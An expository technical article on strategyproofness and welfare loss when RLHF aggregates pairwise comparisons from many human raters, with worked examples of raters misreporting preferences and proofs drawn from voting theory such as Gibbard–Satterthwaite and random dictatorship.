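# Strategyproofness and welfare loss in reward learning from many raters

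## What does it mean for a reward learner to be strategyproof, and how is welfare loss measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks them to mark the better one in each pair, and uses many of these judgements to steer the system towards the responses people prefer. The method has become standard for large language models because nobody can list in advance everything that makes an open-ended answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can describe it.

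Raters also disagree with each other. Two careful raters may prefer opposite answers to a question about politics or medicine, but the developer deploys only one model. Standard practice pools all the comparisons and fits a single score to them, as if every rater were noisily measuring the same quality. When raters have different preferences, pooling acts as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, the fitted score ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival.

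A rater who cares how the model will behave has a reason to misreport their preferences, just as voters sometimes vote tactically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. Collecting comparisons then becomes a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that still work when participants pursue their own ends. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to RLHF. Its model has k raters, each of whom compares n pairs of responses, and it describes every response by d numerical features.

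### From comparisons to a policy

Take a prompt x and a response y. The features φ(x, y) are a list of d numbers that describe the pair. In a language model they usually come from the network itself with its last layer removed, according to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, who worked out the theory for a single rater. Rater i has a reward parameter θᵢ, a vector of d weights, and the rater's reward for the response is the weighted sum of its features:

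rᵢ(x, y) = ⟨θᵢ, φ(x, y)⟩

Suppose d = 2, where the first feature measures how direct an answer is and the second measures how many caveats it has. A rater with weights (1, 0) likes directness and is indifferent to caveats. Features taken from a network rarely have such clear meanings, and developers often keep training them along with the weights. The theory assumes the features are fixed and the same for all raters, so raters differ only in their weights.

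Nobody observes a reward directly. The learner sees choices, and the Bradley–Terry model (also called Bradley–Terry–Luce) connects the two. A rater with reward function r prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y over y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

When two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either one. When the rewards differ by 1, the rater chooses the better response about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88%. Economists call this formula the binary logit model, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, and have long used it to infer what people want from what they choose.

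The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If a rater's reward for every response to a prompt rose by the same amount, the rater's choice probabilities would not change, so no number of comparisons can reveal the level of the reward. Zhu and colleagues fix the level by convention, requiring the weights to sum to zero. Comparisons do reveal the size of the gap between rewards, because a rater with larger gaps labels more consistently, and the learner can estimate the strength of a preference from that consistency.

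From the n labels of rater i the learner can compute the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the labels that the rater gave were most probable:

θ̂ᵢ = the θ that maximises Σⱼ log P_θ(label j)

Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) of the true weights, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. They measure this distance in a norm that counts each direction according to how much the paired responses differed along it. If both responses in every pair have the same number of caveats, the labels contain no information about how the rater feels about caveats, and the estimated weight on caveats can be badly wrong without violating the bound.

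All of this assumes that a rater has stable weights to estimate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that people often answer without holding an opinion or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. When they filtered out the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with no settled view has no true θᵢ to report, so the distinction between an honest and a strategic label becomes unclear. The theory of strategyproof learning applies to raters who know what they want, who presumably also have the most reason to manipulate.

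The last step turns the learned reward into a policy π, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Developers usually train the policy to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two responses' learned scores can shift a lot of probability from one to the other, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small aggregation errors in the reward model can become large ones in the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave the penalty out of their objective and define the reward learner as the whole procedure that maps the k sets of labels to a policy. It may pool the labels, or estimate each rater's weights separately and then combine them.

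### Welfare, suboptimality and the approximation ratio

Let Jᵢ(π) be the reward that rater i can expect from policy π, averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses. Welfare is the mean over raters:

W(π) = (1/k) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π)

When rewards are linear, Jᵢ(π) = ⟨θᵢ, z(π)⟩, where z(π) is the average feature vector that policy π produces. Welfare is then the inner product of z(π) with the average of the raters' weights, so the policy with the highest welfare is the one that would best suit a hypothetical rater with those average weights.

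Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify adding up individual rewards with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose equal weights, assuming that the raters represent the population the model should serve. The sum also needs a common unit across people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that unit comes from label noise, so a decisive rater counts for more than a hesitant one who may care just as much.

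Two measures express how far a policy falls short of π*, the policy with the highest welfare. Suboptimality is a difference and the approximation ratio is a quotient:

SubOpt(π) = W(π*) − W(π)

α(π) = W(π) / W(π*)

A perfect policy has suboptimality 0 and ratio 1. Even with one honest rater, some suboptimality arises because the learner has to estimate the reward. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which a policy that always takes the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. A more cautious policy, which penalizes responses that the comparisons cover poorly, has a loss that scales with √(d/n). Its loss therefore approaches zero as n grows, but losses from conflict between raters can persist even when every report is known exactly.

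### The formal definition

Rater i has true weights θᵢ. An honest rater's labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities that θᵢ implies; call the resulting data Dᵢ. A strategic rater chooses some other weights θ′ᵢ and labels as a person with those weights would, which gives data D′ᵢ. The pairs themselves do not change, because the developer picks them beforehand. Write D₋ᵢ for everybody else's data and π̂(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ) for the policy that the learner computes from the whole. In the definition of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the learner is strategyproof if, for every rater i, every alternative θ′ᵢ and every possible D₋ᵢ,

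E[Jᵢ(π̂(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π̂(D′ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))]

The expectation on each side runs over the random labels of rater i, and Jᵢ uses the true weights on both sides. The learner is ε-strategyproof if the inequality holds once ε is subtracted from the right-hand side:

E[Jᵢ(π̂(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π̂(D′ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] − ε

If a reward learner is ε-strategyproof, no misreport can raise a rater's expected reward by more than ε. Whether a given ε is small or large depends on the range of rewards that policies can produce.

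The definition is strong largely because it must hold for every possible D₋ᵢ. A rater facing a strategyproof learner doesn't need to predict what the other raters will do, because honest labelling is at least as good as any alternative even if all of them lie. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant. The condition only covers one rater deviating alone, so it gives no protection against a group that coordinates its labels. It also doesn't involve payments. Other researchers have designed payments that reward truthful feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. A rater's gain is measured by the deployed policy, so distorting the learned reward helps the rater only if it also changes the model's behaviour.

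Under the definition, a rater chooses which weights to label from before any label exists. Honest and dishonest labels therefore carry the same kind of noise, and the comparison is between the two sets of weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues decided against letting a rater draw honest labels first and then flip some of them, because this would blur strategic manipulation with the correction of noise. For example, suppose a rater slightly prefers one response, but their honest labels are noisy and favour the other 44% of the time. If the rater noticed such a label and changed it, it would be unclear whether they were lying or correcting a mistake.

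This choice narrows the set of lies that the definition covers. A rater could answer one pair as if they liked caveats and the next as if they disliked them, in a pattern that no single weight vector would generate, and the definition would not cover it. Any proof that strategyproof learners must perform badly still applies to a learner that resists every pattern of flipping, because such a learner also resists the lies in the definition. But a learner proven strategyproof in the narrower sense might still be vulnerable to other patterns of flipping.

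Wojtowicz and colleagues model each person as reporting a weight vector instead of labels. A rule is strategyproof if reporting the true vector is never worse for that person than reporting a false one. This separates the aggregation rule from the estimation problem. It also makes the test easier to pass, because a rule can be exactly strategyproof on reported vectors but only ε-strategyproof when the learner must estimate those vectors from noisy labels.

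### Two raters and a profitable lie

An example from Kleine Buening and colleagues has two raters and two responses. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0) and rater 2 has weights (0, 1). If the features are directness and caveats, in that order, rater 1 cares only about directness and rater 2 only about caveats. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2), so it offers some of each. Response b has features (3/4, 0), so it is more direct but has no caveats.

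The learner is Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Huiying Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. With enough comparisons to estimate every reported weight vector perfectly, it deploys the response with the higher average reported reward. If both raters are honest, it deploys response a. But rater 1 could pretend to dislike caveats by labeling as a person with weights (1, −1) would.

| | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's true reward | Welfare | Learner's score, both honest | Learner's score, rater 1 lying |
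|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Response b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The lie halves the score of a and doesn't change the score of b, so the learner switches to b. Rater 1's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The suboptimality is 1/8 and the approximation ratio is 3/4. Because rater 1 gains 1/4 by lying, the learner is not strategyproof, nor is it ε-strategyproof for any ε below 1/4.

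The lie changes rater 1's labels only modestly. Rater 1 prefers b to a by a reward gap of 1/4, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means choosing b in 56% of comparisons between the two. The false weights widen the gap to 3/4 and raise that share to 68%. Any share above 62% would have been enough, because rater 1's reported gap would then exceed rater 2's gap of 1/2 in the other direction. So rater 1 only has to overstate a true preference on this pair. The developer can't find the lie by inspecting the labels, because an honest rater with weights (1, −1) would produce the same kind of labels.

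Pooling the comparisons would not have prevented it. If a and b are the only candidates and each rater supplies the same number of labels, honest raters together choose b 47% of the time, and a single fitted score ranks a first. If rater 1 lies, b's share rises to 53% and the score ranks b first.

In the same example, the two measures of loss respond differently when rewards are shifted or rescaled. Adding 1 to both raters' rewards for both responses changes no label that either rater would give. It leaves the suboptimality of b at 1/8 but raises its approximation ratio from 3/4 to 11/12. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but increases the suboptimality tenfold. The ratio is meaningful only when rewards are non-negative and zero has an agreed meaning. Pairwise comparisons cannot establish that zero point because they reveal only differences in reward. A report of suboptimality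 needs to state the scale of the rewards.

It is easy to make a learner strategyproof if welfare does not matter. The learner could deploy the same policy whatever the raters marked, or obey rater 1 and ignore everybody else. Neither approach weighs the raters' gains and losses against each other. The welfare-maximising learner chooses a because rater 2 would lose more from b (1/2) than rater 1 would gain (1/4). It can compare the two only by responding to how strongly each rater claims to care, and rater 1's lie exploits that response. To remove the incentive to lie, a learner must become less sensitive to reported intensity, which can severely reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof learner attains no more than 1/k of the best attainable welfare.

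## How much welfare is lost if the learner can be manipulated?

Whether a strategyproof learner that attains 1/k of the best welfare is worth using depends on the alternative. A learner that maximises average reported reward finds the best policy if the raters are honest and the comparisons are plentiful. If some raters lie, its welfare loss depends on how many lie and how strong the other raters' preferences are.

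### One rater who exaggerates

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single liar ruins the outcome. It has k raters, two responses and three features. No rater's weight vector may be longer than B, and no feature vector is longer than L. Rater 1 has weights (0, 1, 0), and each of the others has weights (B/(k − 1), 0, 0). For some small number ε, the responses have the features

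φ(a) = (√(L² − 2ε²), 0, 0)

φ(b) = (0, ε, √(L² − ε²))

No rater values the third feature. Rater 1 gets nothing from a and ε from b. The other raters get nothing from b, but their rewards from a add up to almost BL. The learner is again Pessimistic Social Welfare, with enough comparisons to recover every report exactly, and it chooses a if all raters report honestly. If rater 1 instead reports the weights (0, 0, B), which value only the third feature, the total score of b rises to B√(L² − ε²), slightly above that of a, and the learner chooses b. Rater 1 gains ε, while the other raters' total reward falls from almost BL to zero.

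With eleven raters, B = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the raters' combined true reward falls from 0.99 to 0.1, an approximation ratio of about 0.1. The ratio approaches zero as ε does.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the suboptimality is at least BL − 3ε. Their proof gets this bound by summing the raters' rewards, but they define welfare as the average. With the average, the best welfare in the example and the suboptimality are both about BL/k. For the eleven raters, the suboptimality is then 0.08 instead of 0.89. The approximation ratio stays the same because k cancels.

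A different example would not rescue the published figure, at least for one liar among more than two raters. Suppose a is the best response and a lie moves the learner to b. The reported total for b must then be at least as high as the total for a. Rater 1's report can add at most 2BL to the gap between them, since the weights have length at most B and the two feature vectors differ by at most 2L. So the other raters' combined preference for a over b cannot exceed 2BL. Rater 1 gains from the switch, which only reduces the total loss. Dividing by k gives

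SubOpt ≤ 2BL/k

Among 1,000 raters, one profitable lie therefore costs at most 0.2% of BL in average welfare.

The ratio can still collapse, but only when there is little welfare to lose. The honest raters' preferences must be so weak that one person's report can outweigh them all. In the eleven-rater case, each honest rater chooses a over b in 52% of comparisons, while rater 1's false weights favor b in 73%. If every honest rater had the full weight B on the first feature, no single rater could overturn their choice by lying once k exceeded two. The liar also has to exaggerate to the permitted limit. Without a limit, one rater could outweigh any number of others.

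With these numbers, the published lie wins by only 0.995 to 0.990, so small estimation errors could reverse the result. Rater 1 could widen the margin by also pretending to dislike the first feature.

A lie that benefits the rater who tells it can even raise average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, a learner that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. They reuse the two responses from the earlier two-rater example, (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), but give rater 2 the weights (1/2, 1/2). If rater 1 pretends to dislike caveats, the learner switches to the more direct response. The worst-off rater's reward, which the learner is meant to maximise, falls from 1/2 to 3/8, but the average rises from 1/2 to 9/16.

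### When every rater exaggerates

The large welfare loss in the eleven-rater example also depends on ten raters staying honest while the eleventh exaggerates. With only two responses, the learner uses only each rater's reported gap between them, and everyone can report an equally large gap. If all eleven exaggerate, the result is a majority vote, which response a wins ten to one.

A similar result holds for many responses under the box condition, which lets the policy set each feature's average level independently, here anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose that the learner averages the reported weights, that it maximises the resulting reward, and that each reported weight must lie between −B and B. It then sets the level zⱼ of feature j by the sign of the total:

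zⱼ = +1 if Σᵢ θ′ᵢⱼ > 0, and zⱼ = −1 if Σᵢ θ′ᵢⱼ < 0

Rater i's true reward is Σⱼ θᵢⱼzⱼ, so the rater can consider each feature separately. A rater with a positive weight on feature j wants its level to be +1. Reporting +B raises the total as much as one report can, so it secures +1 whenever any report would. A smaller report w fails when the others' total lies between −B and −w. Reporting +B is therefore weakly dominant, and by the same argument, −B is weakly dominant for a rater who dislikes the feature. The size of the true weight no longer affects the report, so someone who mildly prefers caveats reports the same number as someone who insists on them.

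The total is now B times the difference between the number of raters who like the feature and the number who dislike it, so the level follows the majority. A learner that takes the coordinate-wise median of honest weights also follows the majority, because the median is positive when more than half of the weights are positive. With an odd number of raters and no zero weights, the two learners deploy the same policy. Raters have no reason to lie to the median learner here, as long as it observes their reported weights exactly.

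Two groups of three raters illustrate the comparison, with one feature and B = 1.

| Learner and behaviour | True weights 0.2, 0.2, −1 | True weights 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all honest | level −1, welfare 0.20 | level +1, welfare 0.03 |
| Average, only rater 3 exaggerates | level −1, welfare 0.20 | level −1, welfare −0.03 |
| Average, all exaggerate | level +1, welfare −0.20 | level +1, welfare 0.03 |
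| Median, all honest | level +1, welfare −0.20 | level +1, welfare 0.03 |

In the first group, the median overrides one person's strong objection and yields 0.4 less welfare than honest averaging. Averaging loses the same 0.4 once everybody exaggerates. In the second group, the median does as well as honest averaging and better than averaging with a single exaggerator. So the median loses welfare relative to averaging only to the extent that raters would label honestly under averaging even when they could gain by exaggerating. If most raters label honestly whatever the rule, a developer might reasonably prefer the average.

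Majority rule can cause a large welfare loss, whichever learner produces it. For one feature, the loss is greatest when a bare majority has weights just above zero and the minority has weights of −B. The loss then approaches B(k − 1)/k, nearly half the difference between the best and worst outcomes for a rater with the strongest permitted weight. Adding raters reduces the damage from a lone liar but does not reduce this loss.

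The argument depends on a separate limit for each feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead limit the length of the whole weight vector, so a rater who claims more on one feature has less left for the others. The best report then depends on which features are closely contested, and a rater who cares about several features no longer has a dominant report. The box condition also matters because under it a false claim about a feature nobody values changes only that feature's level, which makes the lie from the eleven-rater example harmless.

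A rater also needs to know what the features are to push each one to its limit, and features taken from a neural network are hard to name. With two responses, the rater doesn't need to know the features, because the strategy is to mark the preferred response every time.

### Averaging games in economics

Economists have found a closely related result for votes on a single number. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) analyses a rule in which each voter announces a number, such as the share of a school budget that goes to public schools, and the outcome is the weighted average. Each voter has a favourite value and likes an outcome less the further it is from that value in either direction.

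Renault and Trannoy prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium outcome. Voters who want more than that outcome announce the maximum, and voters who want less announce zero. With four equally weighted voters whose favourites are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, two announce 0, two announce 1, and the outcome is 0.5. This is the median of the four favourites and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the running totals of the voters' weights. Honest averaging also gives 0.5 here because the favourites are symmetrical. With three equally weighted voters at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, honest averaging would give 0.47, while the equilibrium outcome is 0.33.

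Medians of this kind, which add fixed values to the voters' favourites before taking the median, are strategyproof. The equilibrium of the manipulable rule is therefore the same as the outcome of a strategyproof rule when voters are honest. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, extend this finding to a wide range of voting rules. They add that, under generalised averages, voters who keep responding as well as they can to each other's votes reach an equilibrium from any starting point.

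The economists' rule averages voters' positions, so if two of three voters want 1 and the third wants 0, the equilibrium outcome is 2/3, a compromise. A reward learner that averages reward weights and then maximises chooses 1, as the majority wants. To reach the same compromise, it would have to average the feature levels that raters ask for.

The average has a further advantage in the economists' setting. Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that the reporting game of a pure median rule has many equilibria besides the honest one, because no single voter can move the median if everyone announces the same alternative, however bad. Averaging positions rules out these equilibria, but averaging weights and then maximising does not. If three or more raters all claim +B on a feature they dislike, none of them can change its level alone. Such equilibria require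 everyone to play a dominated report, so they are weak predictions under either learner.

Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, measure the welfare lost to strategic voting by dividing the social cost of the worst equilibrium by that of the honest outcome. They call this ratio the price of anarchy. To rule out absurd equilibria, they assume that voters lie only as much as benefits them. When the possible outcomes form a box, the price of anarchy for the mean is between the number of voters and twice that number. Without a box, it has no upper limit. Suppose ten voters choose a point between 0 and 10 by averaging their reports, and nine want 0 while one wants 1. Honest reports give 0.1, but the voter who wants 1 can get it by reporting 10, which raises the social cost, measured as the sum of squared distances, from 0.9 to 9.

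Bailey and Tovey find a price of exactly 1 for the median in a box, even under tie-breaking rules that leave it manipulable. A manipulable rule can therefore do no worse by its own standard when voters lie. Here that standard is total distance to the voters' ideal points, so the result doesn't guarantee anything about average reward. The first group in the table shows how much the two measures can differ.

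### Voting rules that raters could game

Pooled comparisons are a different problem because they act as a Borda count, not an average of weights. *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) compares Borda with plurality, where each voter names one favourite, and veto, where each voter names one alternative to reject. Voters start with honest ballots and take turns changing them, each time choosing the ballot that gives them the best available result. When nobody can gain from another change, the process has reached an equilibrium. The paper compares the final winner's score on the honest ballots with the original winner's score.

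Plurality loses almost nothing, because the final winner had at most one honest vote fewer than the original winner. With 1,000 voters and five alternatives, the ratio of the two scores is at most 1.01. Veto does equally well with three alternatives, but with four or more, its worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of alternatives. With at least four alternatives, Borda's worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of voters.

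The Borda bound suggests that manipulation could also cause large welfare losses in pooled reward learning, but the analogy is loose. The voters behind the bound submit full rankings and watch the standings change, whereas raters usually label fixed pairs before any result exists. The bound also comes from specially constructed electorates.

A winner with a high score can still yield low welfare, and Brânzei and colleagues leave open how manipulation affects total utility. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) finds that under plurality, the worst-case welfare loss grows linearly with the number of voters. If welfare is a sum of bounded utilities, this is a constant loss per voter, even though the winner's score barely changes. The worst case may be unrepresentative. The paper also analyses average cases, and its subtitle is *Iterative Voting Improves Social Welfare*.

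## Why must a strategyproof learner lose welfare as raters multiply?

A developer who wants to rule out profitable lies altogether needs a strategyproof learner. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every such learner does badly on some problem, however many comparisons it is trained on. On a scale where a rater's favourite response is worth 1, its suboptimality with k raters can reach (k − 1)/k, which is 0.8 for five raters and 0.99 for a hundred. Its approximation ratio can fall to 1/k.

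The proof rewrites an election as a reward-learning problem and then applies two impossibility theorems from voting theory. It works for deterministic learners but has a gap for randomized ones, most of which can be closed with shorter arguments.

### Two theorems about voting

Suppose voters each rank a set of alternatives and a rule picks a winner without using chance. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) showed that if at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite wins whatever the others report. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter can do no better than vote for the one they prefer.

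The theorem is about rankings, but it also covers deterministic rules that take numerical rewards as input. Suppose two reward functions rank the responses in the same order, but the rule picks a when a rater reports one and b when the rater reports the other, with everyone else's reports fixed. If both functions rank a above b, a rater whose honest report leads to b would submit the other function instead. A deterministic strategyproof rule must therefore ignore how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) points out that this is less straightforward when the rule selects lotteries.

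Gibbard's second theorem, from 1977, covers rules that use chance. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, state it for voters who maximise expected reward and rules that use only their rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is a mixture of strategyproof unilateral rules and strategyproof duples. A unilateral rule depends on the ranking of one fixed voter. A duple always selects one of two alternatives fixed in advance. The mixture chooses among these component rules at random, and *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) adds that the probabilities must not depend on what the voters report. Random dictatorship is a mixture of k unilateral rules. Drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duples.

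### Turning an election into a reward-learning problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues take a single prompt with m responses and give each response a feature of its own. The feature vector of response ℓ has a 1 in position ℓ and zeros elsewhere, so a rater's weight on feature ℓ is simply the reward for response ℓ. For any ranking, they then construct a rater who holds it:

- the first choice is worth 1
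- the second choice is worth 1 − δ
- the choice in place j, from the third on, is worth δ(m − j)

Here δ is a small positive number. The first two choices are worth almost the same and the rest almost nothing, but the rewards still follow the ranking. Any learner therefore defines a voting rule that replaces each ballot with these rewards and selects the response the learner deploys.

Consider a deterministic learner with exact access to the reported rewards. If it is strategyproof, so is the corresponding voting rule, because any voter who could gain from a false ranking would correspond to a rater who could gain from false rewards. Suppose the learner's loss always stayed below (k − 1)/k by some fixed margin. Then at least three responses must be able to win. If only two could, all raters might share a ranking that puts those two at the bottom, which would make both worth almost nothing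 and bring the loss close to 1. With three or more possible winners, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that one rater is a dictator. This step needs at least four responses, although the condition in the published proof is k ≥ 4, which would mean at least four raters.

An example with five raters shows how much welfare is lost under a dictator. Each rater i ranks a private favourite aᵢ first, a shared response b second, and then the other raters' favourites in numerical order. The table gives the rewards for δ = 0.01.

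| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.224 |
| a₂ | 0.03 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.218 |
| a₃ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.212 |
| a₄ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.206 |
| a₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| b | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 |

The best response is b, but the learner deploys the dictator's favourite, whichever rater is the dictator. The loss lies between 0.77 and 0.79 and the approximation ratio between 0.20 and 0.23. As δ shrinks, the loss approaches 4/5 and the ratio approaches 1/5. With k raters, the same pattern gives b a welfare near 1 and every favourite a welfare near 1/k, so the loss approaches (k − 1)/k and the ratio approaches 1/k. This contradicts the assumption that the loss stays below (k − 1)/k by a fixed margin.

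A dictator's favourite response may be unattainable, since the theorem allows some responses never to win. At most one response can be like this, because if there were two and every rater ranked them first and second, the learner would have to deploy something nearly worthless. We can therefore label the responses so that the dictator's favourite is one that can win.

All five raters would give up almost nothing by accepting b. Rater 1 prefers a₁ to b by only 0.01, so under the Bradley–Terry model they would choose a₁ over b in 50.2% of comparisons. A sensible mediator would propose b. But if the learner switched to b whenever rater 1's preference for a₁ was slight, rater 1 would report a strong preference to get a₁.

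The published proof adds up the raters' rewards instead of averaging them, as in the lone-liar example. This choice makes no difference here, because the proof also divides by the best attainable total, and the best average approaches 1.

### Random dictatorship attains the bound

No general guarantee better than 1/k is possible, but a guarantee of 1/k is, provided that rewards are non-negative and the learner knows them exactly. Random dictatorship achieves it. Let πᵢ be the policy that rater i likes best, and deploy each πᵢ with probability 1/k. The expected welfare is

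(1/k) Σᵢ W(πᵢ) ≥ (1/k) Σᵢ (1/k) Jᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ (1/k) Σᵢ (1/k) Jᵢ(π*) = (1/k) W(π*)

The first inequality counts only the drawn rater's reward, which is valid when no reward is negative. The second holds because rater i likes πᵢ at least as much as π*. The rule is strategyproof because a rater's report matters only when that rater is drawn, and an honest report then gets them their favourite policy. In the five-rater instance, the expected welfare is 0.212, or 21% of the best attainable.

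Wojtowicz and colleagues show that drawing a new rater for every prompt gives each rater the same expected reward as drawing one rater for all prompts, so developers don't have to let one person determine all of the model's behavior.

The guarantee fails if rewards can be negative. For example, suppose a policy can set one feature anywhere between −1 and 1, and four raters give that feature weight −0.2 while a fifth gives it weight 1. The best level is 1, with welfare 0.04. Random dictatorship chooses −1 four times out of five, for an expected welfare of −0.024. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases random dictatorship can fall below any fraction of the optimum, however small.

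The guarantee, like the approximation ratio, depends on which reward level counts as zero. Adding 1 to every reward in this example restores the guarantee and raises random dictatorship's ratio to 0.94.

### Does the proof cover learners that use chance?

Random dictatorship uses chance deliberately, but even a deterministic learner produces a lottery when it has a finite number of labels, because its policy depends on labels drawn at random. The definition of strategyproofness averages over those draws. The part of the proof that deals with chance therefore applies to any real dataset.

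Kleine Buening and colleagues add many shared responses b₁, …, b_K and consider K versions of the instance, making a different shared response everybody's second choice in each. They describe a strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duples. Each duple chooses between only two responses, so at least one of the K shared responses wins through duples with probability at most 2/K. In the version where that response is everybody's second choice, dictators still pick their private favourites. Expected welfare is therefore at most about 1/k + 2/K, which approaches 1/k as K grows.

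This description leaves out some of the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that a unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. For example, it can toss a coin between one voter's top two alternatives. A voter gains nothing by lying under such a rule. If the learner draws a rater at random and then tosses the coin, it deploys b half the time in the five-rater instance. Its expected welfare is 0.60 and its loss is 0.39, about half of what the theorem requires.

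A different instance fixes this. Each of the five raters has 99 private responses worth almost 1, and the shared response ranks 100th for everybody, also worth almost 1. A step from another proof by Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen limits how often a unilateral rule can select the shared response. We can assume the responses are renamed at random before the rule runs, since this cannot make its worst case worse. If the rule then selected the shared response with probability above 1/100, at least one of the 99 responses ranked above it would have a lower probability, and the rater whose report the rule uses could gain by swapping the two. Duples select the shared response with probability at most 2/496, because there are 496 responses in all. Together, these limits keep expected welfare to at most about 0.21. This instance needs weight vectors of length about 10 instead of 1.4, so the model's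 limit B must allow them.

Strength of preference poses a harder problem. Gibbard's theorem assumes that honesty is optimal for every reward function consistent with a voter's ranking. The construction guarantees this for only one reward function per ranking, with values 1, 1 − δ and almost 0. That is enough for deterministic rules, where voters compare certain outcomes, but not for randomized rules, because a ranking doesn't always determine which of two lotteries a voter prefers.

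Suppose that, given the other raters' reports, a learner offers rater 1 either response b for certain or a lottery that yields a with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1. The learner selects whichever option has the higher expected reward according to rater 1's report, so rater 1 has no reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that all strategyproof rules work this way, giving each rater the best item on a menu that their own report cannot change.

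With rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0 for a, b and c, rater 1 gets b. With rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, the ranking is the same, but rater 1 gets the lottery, which is worth 0.9. The voting rule constructed in the proof receives only the ranking a, b, c, fills in rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0, and selects b. A voter whose true rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0 would do better by submitting the ranking a, c, b, which leads to the lottery. So although the learner is strategyproof, the voting rule built from it is not strategyproof in the sense that Gibbard's theorem requires, and the published argument fails for learners that respond to intensity in this way.

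Strategyproof learners that use the sizes of rewards can outperform those that use only rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen study the case of three alternatives, with each voter's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With many voters, the best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees at most 64.1% of the best attainable welfare. They construct another strategyproof rule that guarantees more than 66.0%. This rule sometimes picks a voter at random and makes the odds of the outcome depend on how much that voter likes their second choice.

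The published proof cites Gibbard's later 1978 paper, but that paper doesn't fill the gap. According to Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, it covers only voters who choose from a finite set of strategies, which excludes reports of arbitrary numerical rewards. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, Barberà, Bogomolnaia and van der Stel (1998) present a large class of strategyproof lottery rules for people who maximise expected reward. Nobody has explicitly described all such rules, and Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a long-standing open problem.

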